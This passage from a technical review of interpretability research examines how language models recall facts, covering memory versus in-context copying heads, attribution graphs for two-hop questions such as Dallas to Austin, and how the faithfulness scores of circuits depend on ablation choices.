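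They don't claim that the results of Meng and colleagues came about this way. The peak is clearest for exact recall, which supports the original idea that these MLP layers retrieve facts. But it is a mistake to apply the average to each prompt in the sample. Even if "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" was one of a thousand prompts behind such a peak, the model may have answered it from the sound of the name.

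The same problem affects any search for a circuit over a whole relation. The circuit that Yao and colleagues found for people's native languages could mix components that retrieve facts about famous people with components that guess a language from a name. A high score for the circuit wouldn't distinguish recall from guessing. Researchers can reduce the problem by sorting the prompts first and measuring each group on its own.

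### When the prompt contradicts the model

Models can also copy an answer from the prompt. Researchers study this by inserting a false statement that contradicts the memorised answer. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. They paired each of 248 countries and territories with every wrong capital, which gave nearly 63,000 prompts, and counted how often GPT-2 and Pythia models gave the memorised answer ("Warsaw") or the one in the prompt ("London").

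The models gave the memorised answer more often for countries that occur frequently in the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They were less likely to adopt a frequent false capital, such as Beijing, than an obscure one, such as Palikir. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, relied more on memory, and this preference appeared first for the most frequent countries.

Yu and colleagues then used direct logit attribution, with the two cities as target and foil, to find attention heads that promote the answer from one source. They selected one "memory head" and one "in-context head" from the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B and multiplied each head's value vectors, which carry the information the head moves, by a constant. Multiplying the memory head's vectors by −0.7, the best constant for suppressing it, increased answers from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and reduced memorised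 answers from 43% to 4%.

This is a large effect for a single head, but a negative constant reverses the head's output rather than just switching it off, so a head that had raised "Warsaw" now lowers it. The experiment shows that this head can control the answer, but it overstates how much the head contributes in an ordinary run.

Making the model recall was much harder than making it copy. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention isn't enough if MLP layers hold the facts. *To Copy or Not to Copy: Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall* (2026) reports a similar imbalance.

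The memory head seems to help with places, but there is no sign that it promotes memorised answers in general. Its weights mostly promote geographical words, and when Yu and colleagues applied the same changes to the more varied prompts of CounterFact, both memorised and copied answers became rarer and invalid ones more common.

### Suppressing the copy

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts from CounterFact and a different prompt format: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the false answer ("Google") above the true one ("Apple") in 96% of 10,000 prompts, and Pythia 6.9B did so in about 70%.

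They first used logit inspection, a method that Geva and colleagues had also used, to convert internal vectors into token scores. In the early layers of GPT-2, "Apple" scored highest at the subject, and "Google" scored highest at its own position in the false statement. Attention layers then moved most of this information to the last position, and MLP layers contributed less.

Two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of everything that favoured the true answer, "Apple", over the false one, "Google". These heads mostly draw on the word "Google" in the prompt and lower its score. They raise the score of "Apple" less than the average head in their layers does. So they stop the model from copying, but apparently contribute no information about who developed the iPhone.

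A logit difference alone can't show whether the model recalled, guessed or copied its answer, so Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to check the two answers separately is particularly important when the foil is in the prompt.

Ortu and colleagues tested the two heads by multiplying the attention weight each gives to the position of "Google" by 5, which raised the share of true answers in GPT-2 from 4% to 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia raised it from about 30% to 50%. By their account, the heads work by suppressing "Google", so the model probably retrieves no more than before but copies less, and "Apple" can become the top prediction with the support it already had. They nevertheless describe this as boosting factual recall.

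### What the replication found

Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that the model gets right when nothing contradicts them. But when Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, they found that the true answer was GPT-2's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, and Pythia's for 9,137. On the remaining prompts, a false answer is weak evidence that copying overrode recall, because the model may have had little to recall.

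After filtering the prompts again, Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed most of the original findings. Attention layers mattered more than MLP layers, and a few specialised heads favoured the true answer by suppressing the false one. But they found no sign in Pythia that the subject's position encodes the true answer, and they note that the original results don't show it either.

The findings carried over less well to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model whose heads were much less specialised. Switching off the main copying head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to at most 22%. Logit inspection may miss the important heads in this model, or the choice between the true and the copied answer may depend on many heads.

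Wording mattered as much as the intervention did. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", and also tried other opening words in place of "Redefine". The table shows GPT-2's true answers as a share of all answers that were either the true or the false one:

| Prompt | Ordinary model | Two heads modified |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", sentence repeated | 5.0% | 46.1% |
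| "Review", sentence repeated | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Validate", sentence repeated | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question had about the same effect as modifying the heads. This suggests that GPT-2 usually answers "Google" in the original format because it is repeating a sentence, and that it hardly responds to the instruction to redefine. The 94% also leaves out about 1,400 of the 4,329 question prompts, which received neither answer after the modification. The true answer came first in only about 64% of all the question prompts.

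The most serious problem is that in many prompts the model can copy the true answer as well as the false one, so these prompts don't test memory against copying. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and nearly all of these asked which company makes a product. The product's name usually begins with the company's, as in "Microsoft Office 2007" or "Honda Aviator". When Dotsinski and colleagues modified the two heads and looked at each domain separately, the true answer won most often only in vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. In a second dataset with few product names, the effect was weaker still, although only 228 prompts passed the filters.

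### Conflicts in newer models

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the behavioural part of the capitals study on 31 models and added five other relations. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory. In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised answer was more common for frequently mentioned countries, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These two models may have been trained on so much text that they learned even the capitals of rarely mentioned countries well. The study's estimates of how often each country is mentioned may also differ from the frequencies in Qwen's training data, which isn't public.

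The wording of the question strongly affected the answer. With the wording that Yu and colleagues used, Qwen3-14B chose the memorised capital in 0% of cases. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the same words for another country), it did so in 95%. Inserting 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of copied answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by up to 39 percentage points in other models. It is therefore hard to say that a given model generally favours answers from memory or from context. The tests included both base and chat models, but all received plain text without chat formatting, so chat models may behave differently in normal use.

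Even an irrelevant passage can displace a stored answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models did not use the answer they had learned when such a passage came first, in over 60% of cases.

Fouilhé and colleagues also show why it is essential to test models without a false statement in the prompt. Small models almost never gave the right author of a book when the prompt named a false one. This isn't evidence that they relied on the prompt over memory, because GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author in 0% of cases even without the false statement.

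The heads may not have fixed roles. Fouilhé and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Gaotang Li, Yuzhong Chen and Hanghang Tong that "memory heads" and "context heads" can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A head's label may therefore apply only to the prompts researchers used to identify the head.

In vision-language models, which take images as well as text, the false information can come from a picture. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested five such models, which answered 86% to 96% of questions correctly when the image agreed with stored knowledge or the question was only about the image. When a question asked for stored knowledge and the image contradicted it, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because the models reported what the image showed. Larger versions did better on these questions, with Qwen-VL improving from 17.7% at 3 billion parameters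 to 55.7% at 7 billion. Patching the residual stream restored answers earlier and more strongly in one direction than in the other. The paper concludes that visual information is in place before stored knowledge.

Ortu and Jin extended their work to images in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025). Jin and Harrasse's seminar slides, *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, describe an example in which Mark Zuckerberg wears an Amazon shirt and the model has to complete a sentence about the logos he promotes. The experiment intervenes on 20 heads that favour the stored answer ("Facebook") and 20 that favour the image. It also masks the parts of the image that the second group attends to most, which is a useful check that those heads respond to the shirt.

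### Checks before claiming recall

Before researchers claim that a circuit retrieves a stored fact, they need evidence that the model was retrieving one on the prompts they used. For the Merkel prompt, that means at least the following:

1. **The model answers correctly without help.** "German" should be its top prediction on the bare prompt, with no false statement, hint or unrelated passage before it.
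2. **The answer isn't in the prompt.** This includes the subject's name, which rules out "Microsoft Office" for questions about its maker.
3. **The answer survives rewording.** The model should also answer "German" when the prompt asks for Merkel's native language or first language.
4. **The answer depends on the subject.** If the model also ranks "German" first after "Her mother tongue is", the prompt may need no fact about Merkel.
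5. **The answer doesn't follow from the name alone.** Invented people with German-sounding names show how far the sound of a name can take the model.

The fifth check should also influence the choice of counterfactual prompt, because patching between Merkel and Gates can't separate a stored fact from a guess based on the name. Steven Spielberg would be a better counterfactual for Merkel than Gates. His surname sounds German but his mother tongue is English, so a component that responds only to German-sounding names should have similar activations on both prompts, and patching it should have little effect. If the model answers "German" for Spielberg too, it is probably relying on the name.

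When a prompt contains a false statement, researchers should also try several wordings, since one phrase can reverse the result. They should report true, false and other answers separately so that they don't mistake damage to the model for a shift from copying to recall. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), which studies conflicts with both text and images, records how often a model gives neither the true nor the false answer after its MLP layers are ablated.

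## Can these methods follow an answer that needs two facts?

Completing "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" correctly requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so a model that uses both facts in turn has to represent the state internally before it answers. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Texas the bridge entity.

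A correct answer doesn't show that the model took both steps. It may have memorised a similar sentence, or it may associate Dallas with Austin. Knowing both facts doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain together up to four facts. Of the two-hop questions for which a model could answer each step separately, Llama 3 8B still got 41% wrong and GPT-J got 56% wrong.

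### Changing the fact in the middle

If a researcher replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland", the correct answer becomes "Sacramento". But the city, the state and the capital all change together, so this test provides little evidence about the role of the state. Activation patching at the city's name has the same problem. The vector from the Oakland prompt carries information about Oakland as well as California, so a model that had memorised a link between Oakland and Sacramento would also change its answer.

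A better counterfactual keeps "Dallas" in the prompt and changes only the model's internal representation of the state. If the answer depends on Texas, replacing it with California should produce "Sacramento". To separate the state from the city within the same vector, researchers have to work with units smaller than whole layers or attention heads.

### How to build an attribution graph

Two companion papers from Anthropic trace answers that need two facts using attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

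They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers. It consists of features that are inactive most of the time and often respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

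Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists how active that layer's features are, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitated MLP output. The matrices $W$ are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training pushes $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ towards the real MLP output and penalises having many active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas experiment, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

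Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's in about 50% of cases, excluding tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence. For Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms to restore whatever the transcoder missed. They also fix the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model produces the same output on this prompt as the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence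 that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

With these values fixed, features affect each other linearly. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likeliest answers. The edge from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its direct connection to the target. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input, before the threshold. To take invented numbers, a Dallas feature with an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2 to a Texas feature. If the other edges contribute 1, the Texas feature's input is 3. Direct logit attribution divides up the answer's score in a similar way, but an attribution graph also divides up the input to every feature along the way.

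Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm next prunes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer, either directly or through other nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group related features by hand.

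The error terms stay in the graph as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Nobody can interpret them or trace a path back through them.

Fixing the attention weights also limits the graph, which shows what an attention head moved but not why it attended to that position. This matters for a dispute about the last stage of single-fact recall. Chughtai and colleagues think the model adds up partial answers, while Geva and colleagues think the relation guides what attention extracts from the subject. When Ameisen and colleagues traced "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in the 18-layer model, they found one path from Jordan to basketball and another from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. These paths fit the view of Chughtai and colleagues, but a graph with fixed attention couldn't have shown the relation guiding attention.

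### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the Dallas prompt. In the graph for Haiku, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". Dallas features also have direct positive connections to Austin features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps while also using a shortcut.

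They then tested the graph on Haiku itself by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals led to answers that weren't capitals.

For the main test, Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the California features in it. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku's output changed to "Sacramento". Features for other places also changed the answer, but those for places outside the United States had to be activated more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a mechanism that normally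 works with states.

The swap is stronger evidence than the graph because Haiku itself produced "Sacramento", while the graph describes the replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this argument and adds that if the replacement model misrepresented Haiku's computation, the effects it predicts would tend not to appear in Haiku. The swap also tests a more specific prediction than suppression does, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it answer "Sacramento".

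However, the swap doesn't measure how much the ordinary answer depends on Texas. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, and a strong enough signal could override the direct route from Dallas even if that route is normally enough to produce "Austin".

Some of the other checks are weaker than they look, because the method fixes activations up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the direct effects on features before that layer agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the model's final output.

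### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and they say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They describe the examples as existence proofs, so the Dallas result shows that Haiku can use a bridge entity, but not how often it does.

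Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in both the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer, which is a problem for two-hop questions because the second step depends on the first.

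Some graphs don't show the retrieval at all. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to features that respond to the letter B, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention.

Error terms can also hide a fact. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that passes through features rather than error terms. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source implementation, reports a score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model's weights and kept the transcoder trained on the unedited model. The score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, making the graph less informative there, but hardly changed on related prompts about other facts.

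### Tests by other researchers

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode, found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. Texas features activated first, then features that promote "Austin", and there were also direct paths from Dallas to the answer. They caution that each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how the model reached "Austin" but not how it stores facts in general. Several of the original researchers took part, so this isn't an independent check.

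The bridge entity appears in the graphs for many other places. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) built graphs for 100 questions of this kind, one for each US state and 50 for other countries. An automated procedure found a group of features for the state or country in 97 of them, and human reviewers found such features in two of the remaining three.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested whether features like these control the answer. They used Gemma-2-2B and one city from each of the 50 states. For every ordered pair of states, they suppressed features from the first state's graph, amplified features from the second's, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. As a control, they did the same with equal numbers of random features from the same layers. They also tested three other kinds of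 two-hop question:

| Question | Swaps | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For the states, they also swapped the features with the most influence in the graph, whatever their labels, and only 4.2% of these swaps succeeded. So the labels pick out features that matter for the particular answer. Attention was free to change in these experiments, which makes the result more convincing than if it had been fixed.

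The 72.8% counts the best result for each pair. Birardi and Paulo tried features for the city, the state, the capital and every combination of these, and searched for a better strength if the first one failed. They treated the random features the same way, so the comparison is fair. But a swap that amplifies features for Sacramento itself could succeed even if the model never used California, so the 72.8% isn't a success rate for swapping the bridge entity alone.

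Interfering with the bridge entity doesn't always remove the answer. *ADAG* (2026) steered groups of components in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Dallas example. After it steered a group labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" remained the most likely answer at 52.7%, followed by "Oklahoma" at 22.1%. Steering several less relevant groups left "Austin" at 94% to 97%. The answer may have survived because the model has a direct route from Dallas to Austin, or because the group didn't contain everything the model represents about Texas.

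The best independent support comes from a test that needs no transcoder. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, used the Jacobian lens, which converts an internal vector into words by estimating how small changes at that layer affect the final output on average. The lens also provides a direction in the model's internal space for each word. To replace "Texas" with "California" in a vector $h$, they took the dot product of $h$ with the "Texas" direction, $c = h \cdot u_{\text{Texas}}$, and changed the vector to

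$$h_{\text{new}} = h - c\,u_{\text{Texas}} + s\,|c|\,u_{\text{California}}$$

where the two $u$ vectors are the words' directions, scaled to length one, and $s$ sets the strength of the new word. This removes the part of the vector that lies along "Texas", adds a multiple of it along "California", and leaves the rest alone.

In Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers, the lens ranked "Texas" highly at the Dallas token from layer 6. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at that token in layer 21 changed the answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). Across a larger set of questions about the capital of a city's state or country, such swaps could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time. All later layers ran normally after the edit, so this result doesn't depend on fixed attention or a replacement model.

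"Texas" was also readable at the last token of the prompt, at layer 25, shortly before "Austin" appeared there. But Zahedi and colleagues edited the state or country at that position and found that the model didn't use it. A researcher who only read the vectors could easily have mistaken this later "Texas" for the step that leads to "Austin".

### Does the first fact always come first?

In the Dallas example, the model seems to work out Texas in earlier layers and Austin in later ones. Liu and colleagues tested whether this order holds in general. They used questions from MQuAKE for which the model answered both the full question and each separate step correctly. This gave them 408 questions for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama 3 8B.

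To read an internal vector, they used a method called Patchscopes. It inserts the vector into a second prompt that gets the model to describe whatever the vector represents, after examples such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". Liu and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the description mentioned each entity. The table compares the first bridge entity, read at the last token of the subject, with the final answer, read at the last token of the question:

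| Facts needed | GPT-J, bridge entity | GPT-J, answer | Llama 3, bridge entity | Llama 3, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

Liu and colleagues use the term layer-order inversion for cases where the answer becomes readable before the first bridge entity. On average, this happened only in Llama 3 on questions that need four facts, but it was more common in individual questions. In Llama 3, the answer came first in 37.2% of two-fact questions, 46.0% of three-fact questions and 69.8% of four-fact questions. These percentages cover only the 559 questions for which both entities were readable at some layer, less than half of the total.

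Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, sometimes including the final answer, and that attention in later layers selects from them. Some early answers may instead be guesses. A vector at the end of a question about a country could produce the name of a commonly mentioned country without drawing on the subject. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce such chance matches by keeping only the 10% of descriptions most similar to the question. The inversion for four facts remained, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the filter.

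They also tested whether the early answer has any effect. They inserted activations from a run with a scrambled subject into the normal run, one at a time, and measured how far the correct answer's probability fell. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the end of the question had a larger effect than replacing activations at the subject's position, and the effect grew with the number of facts. In Llama 3, replacing those early-layer activations had a much smaller effect than replacing activations at the subject's position. The inversion is clearest in Llama 3, where the early layers at the end of the question seem to matter least.

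The inversion challenges the general claim that models resolve chained facts one after another, in successive layers, but it doesn't overturn the Dallas result. The swaps show that changing Texas changes the answer, which can be true even if a trace of "Austin" appears before "Texas" does. The direct connections from Dallas to Austin could produce such a trace. To find out whether Llama 3 uses an answer that appears early, researchers would need to swap only that answer and leave the rest of the vector unchanged, as Zahedi and colleagues did with Texas. The noise experiment replaces the whole activation, so it can't separate the effect of an early answer from the effect of everything else in the activation.

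## How is a proposed circuit scored, and can the score be trusted?

Most of the experiments so far change only one component or a small group, which can show that those components matter. A proposed circuit carries the larger claim that its components produce the behaviour and the rest of the model contributes little. To test that claim, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the result with the full model.

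### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for the indirect object task by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model when everything outside it is ablated. It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The full model is perfectly faithful and complete, so meeting those two criteria shows little unless the circuit is also small.

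A faithful circuit can be incomplete. Suppose two attention heads each carry enough information about Merkel for the model to answer "German". A circuit with only one of them may reproduce the answer. But if a researcher removes that head from both the circuit and the full model, the model still answers "German" while the circuit no longer does.

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

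$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}}}{D_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

Here *D* is the logit difference, the target's logit minus the foil's. At 100%, the circuit's logit difference equals the full model's. Above 100%, it is larger, and below 0%, the circuit gives the foil a higher logit than the target.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, start from a different zero point. They subtract the score of the empty circuit, which is the model with every component ablated:

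$$f = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{empty}}}{D_{\text{model}} - D_{\text{empty}}}$$

In the invented example, suppose the full model's logit difference on the Merkel prompt is +4 and the circuit's is +3. If the ablated activations come from the Gates prompt, the empty circuit's is −3. The first formula gives 3/4, or 75%, and the second gives 6/7, or about 86%.

### What each ablation removes

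Both scores depend on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. For the Merkel prompt, the three usual choices have these effects:

| Ablation | Information about Merkel | Information that the prompt asks for a language |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Removed | Removed |
| Mean over many people's mother-tongue prompts | Removed | Kept |
| Resampling from the Gates prompt | Replaced with information about Gates | Kept |

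Mean ablation and resampling remove only what differs between the prompts. Under resampling, the ablated components also carry information about Bill Gates, so they may favour "English", and the circuit has to outweigh them.

A circuit that passes under zero ablation must therefore include whatever processes the words "mother tongue". The other two ablations don't require this, because components outside the circuit still supply that information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the ablation partly defines the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the indirect object circuit to include the components that make the model output a name, and mean ablation if they take that step for granted.

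### One circuit, many scores

The replacement value is only one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify:

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Units of the circuit | Layers, attention heads, neurons or learned features |
| What to ablate | Whole components, single connections, or paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, another prompt's activation, or noise |
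| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit leaves out |
| Direction | Destroy the clean answer, or restore it in a counterfactual run |
| What to change | The circuit, or everything outside it |

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same six choices. Even tests with the same aim can differ. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers can restore its clean activations in a counterfactual run or ablate everything outside it in a clean run. In the first test, information about the clean prompt can leave the circuit and reach the answer through other components. The second test prevents this.

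Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect object circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. They ablated whole attention heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and only at positions where the circuit didn't use those heads. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. The score rose substantially when they ablated single connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they ablated at every position, and also when they resampled instead of averaging, though the drop from resampling was statistically clear only for whole heads.

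Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the test that best matches their hypothesis ablates connections at those positions. The median score in that test was well above 100%.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions. When they restricted the circuit to the positions it specified, its scores fell so far that they suspect significant computation happens outside it.

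Some of this variation is legitimate, because zero and mean ablation measure different things and can therefore give different results. But the indirect object score also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average that replaced each head, and that number isn't part of any hypothesis about the model.

### Averaging over prompts

Another such choice is the order in which the researcher averages and divides. Take two invented prompts:

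| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average | 2.05 | 1.75 | |

Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%, while averaging the two percentages gives 288%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gives substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

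The 288% comes almost entirely from the second prompt, where the model barely prefers one answer over the other, so the circuit's small error becomes a huge percentage. In the real data, a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Tan and colleagues, in their study of model errors, exclude prompts with a logit difference below 1. Doing the same here would remove such cases, but the score would then apply only to prompts on which the model has a clear preference.

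A less obvious fault of the 85% is that errors on individual prompts partly cancel in the averages. The circuit's logit difference is 1 too low on the first prompt and 0.4 too high on the second, so its average is only 0.3 below the model's. This also happens with the indirect object circuit, whose scores for individual prompts vary so much that the middle half of them can span 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case too.

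### Athletes and a toy model

Miller and colleagues also retested the circuit that the Google DeepMind team proposed for recalling which sport an athlete plays. The circuit often produced the right sport under mean ablation, but its accuracy was 0% under resampling, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three sports.

The circuit may still carry information about the athlete despite scoring 0%. The counterfactual athlete always plays a different sport, so resampling makes everything outside the circuit favour a wrong answer. When Miller and colleagues ablated the entire model, using averages gave about 33% and resampling gave 0%. They add that the Google DeepMind team wanted to find where the lookup happens, not a full circuit, so the retest doesn't refute its hypothesis.

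Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to say which score is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had written to carry out a known program. One program computes, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. In the compiled model, a connection from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each character.

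Character positions are the same for every string, so resampling preserves this information. The model therefore doesn't need the connection under resampling, but does need it under zero ablation, which destroys the information. As a result, the same model on the same prompts has two "true" circuits, one for each ablation method.

An earlier study by Conmy and colleagues overlooked this. It treated the circuit defined by zero ablation as correct, but tested three search algorithms that used resampling or approximations of it. None fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues adapted the algorithms to work with connections and compared their results with the circuit defined by resampling, all three recovered it perfectly. The earlier errors came from the mismatch between ablations, so a study that scores a method against a "known" circuit needs to use the ablation that defined the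 circuit.

The equivalent question for facts is whether recognising the relation is part of recall. The circuits that Yao and colleagues found with zero ablation can include that step. Comparing a prompt about Merkel with one about Gates cancels it out, because both prompts use the same relation. The sizes and scores of the two kinds of circuit therefore aren't comparable.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

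Even an unreliable score could be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* with pairs of circuits of the same size. On 100 prompts, they measured each circuit's faithfulness, mainly as the similarity between its probabilities for all possible answers and the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often its top answer matched the full model's. For one task with many valid answers, they counted how often the circuit gave a valid one. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the second measure.

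The experiments covered four tasks with published circuits in trained language models, including the indirect object task, and ten small models whose computations were known. The first experiment compared variants of each known circuit, made by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with others. Resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of variants in the language-model tasks. Zero ablation did much worse, misranking 53.4% of pairs on a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year. On that task, the circuits it wrongly ranked higher gave valid answers 25.5 percentage points less often than those it ranked lower.

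In the second experiment, the circuits came from four automated search methods. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs, with the four methods pooled:

| | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained language models | 18.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 |
| Models with known computations | 8.7 | 12.0 | 28.9 |

The second measure always used resampling, so the higher rates for mean and zero ablation partly repeat the finding that ablations disagree. Under resampling, the wrongly preferred circuits from automated searches in language models were only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse on average. Some of these reversals may be noise, because each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three replacement prompts each, and one point is just three answers out of 300 when a prompt has a single answer. However, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs of variants in the language-model tasks differed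 by at least five points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive input from those outside it. If that input comes from another prompt, the components inside may behave in ways they never would in the full model, and a circuit can score well because it handles the distorted input. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside both circuits. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then had the higher faithfulness score, and this also held on new prompts. In 60 of those pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough.

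The experiment supports Geng and colleagues' explanation, but they tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair, so every ranking had many chances to flip. The 96% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of correctly ranked pairs that the same search can reverse. They also acknowledge that restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute itself, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. None of their four language-model tasks requires recalling a stored fact.

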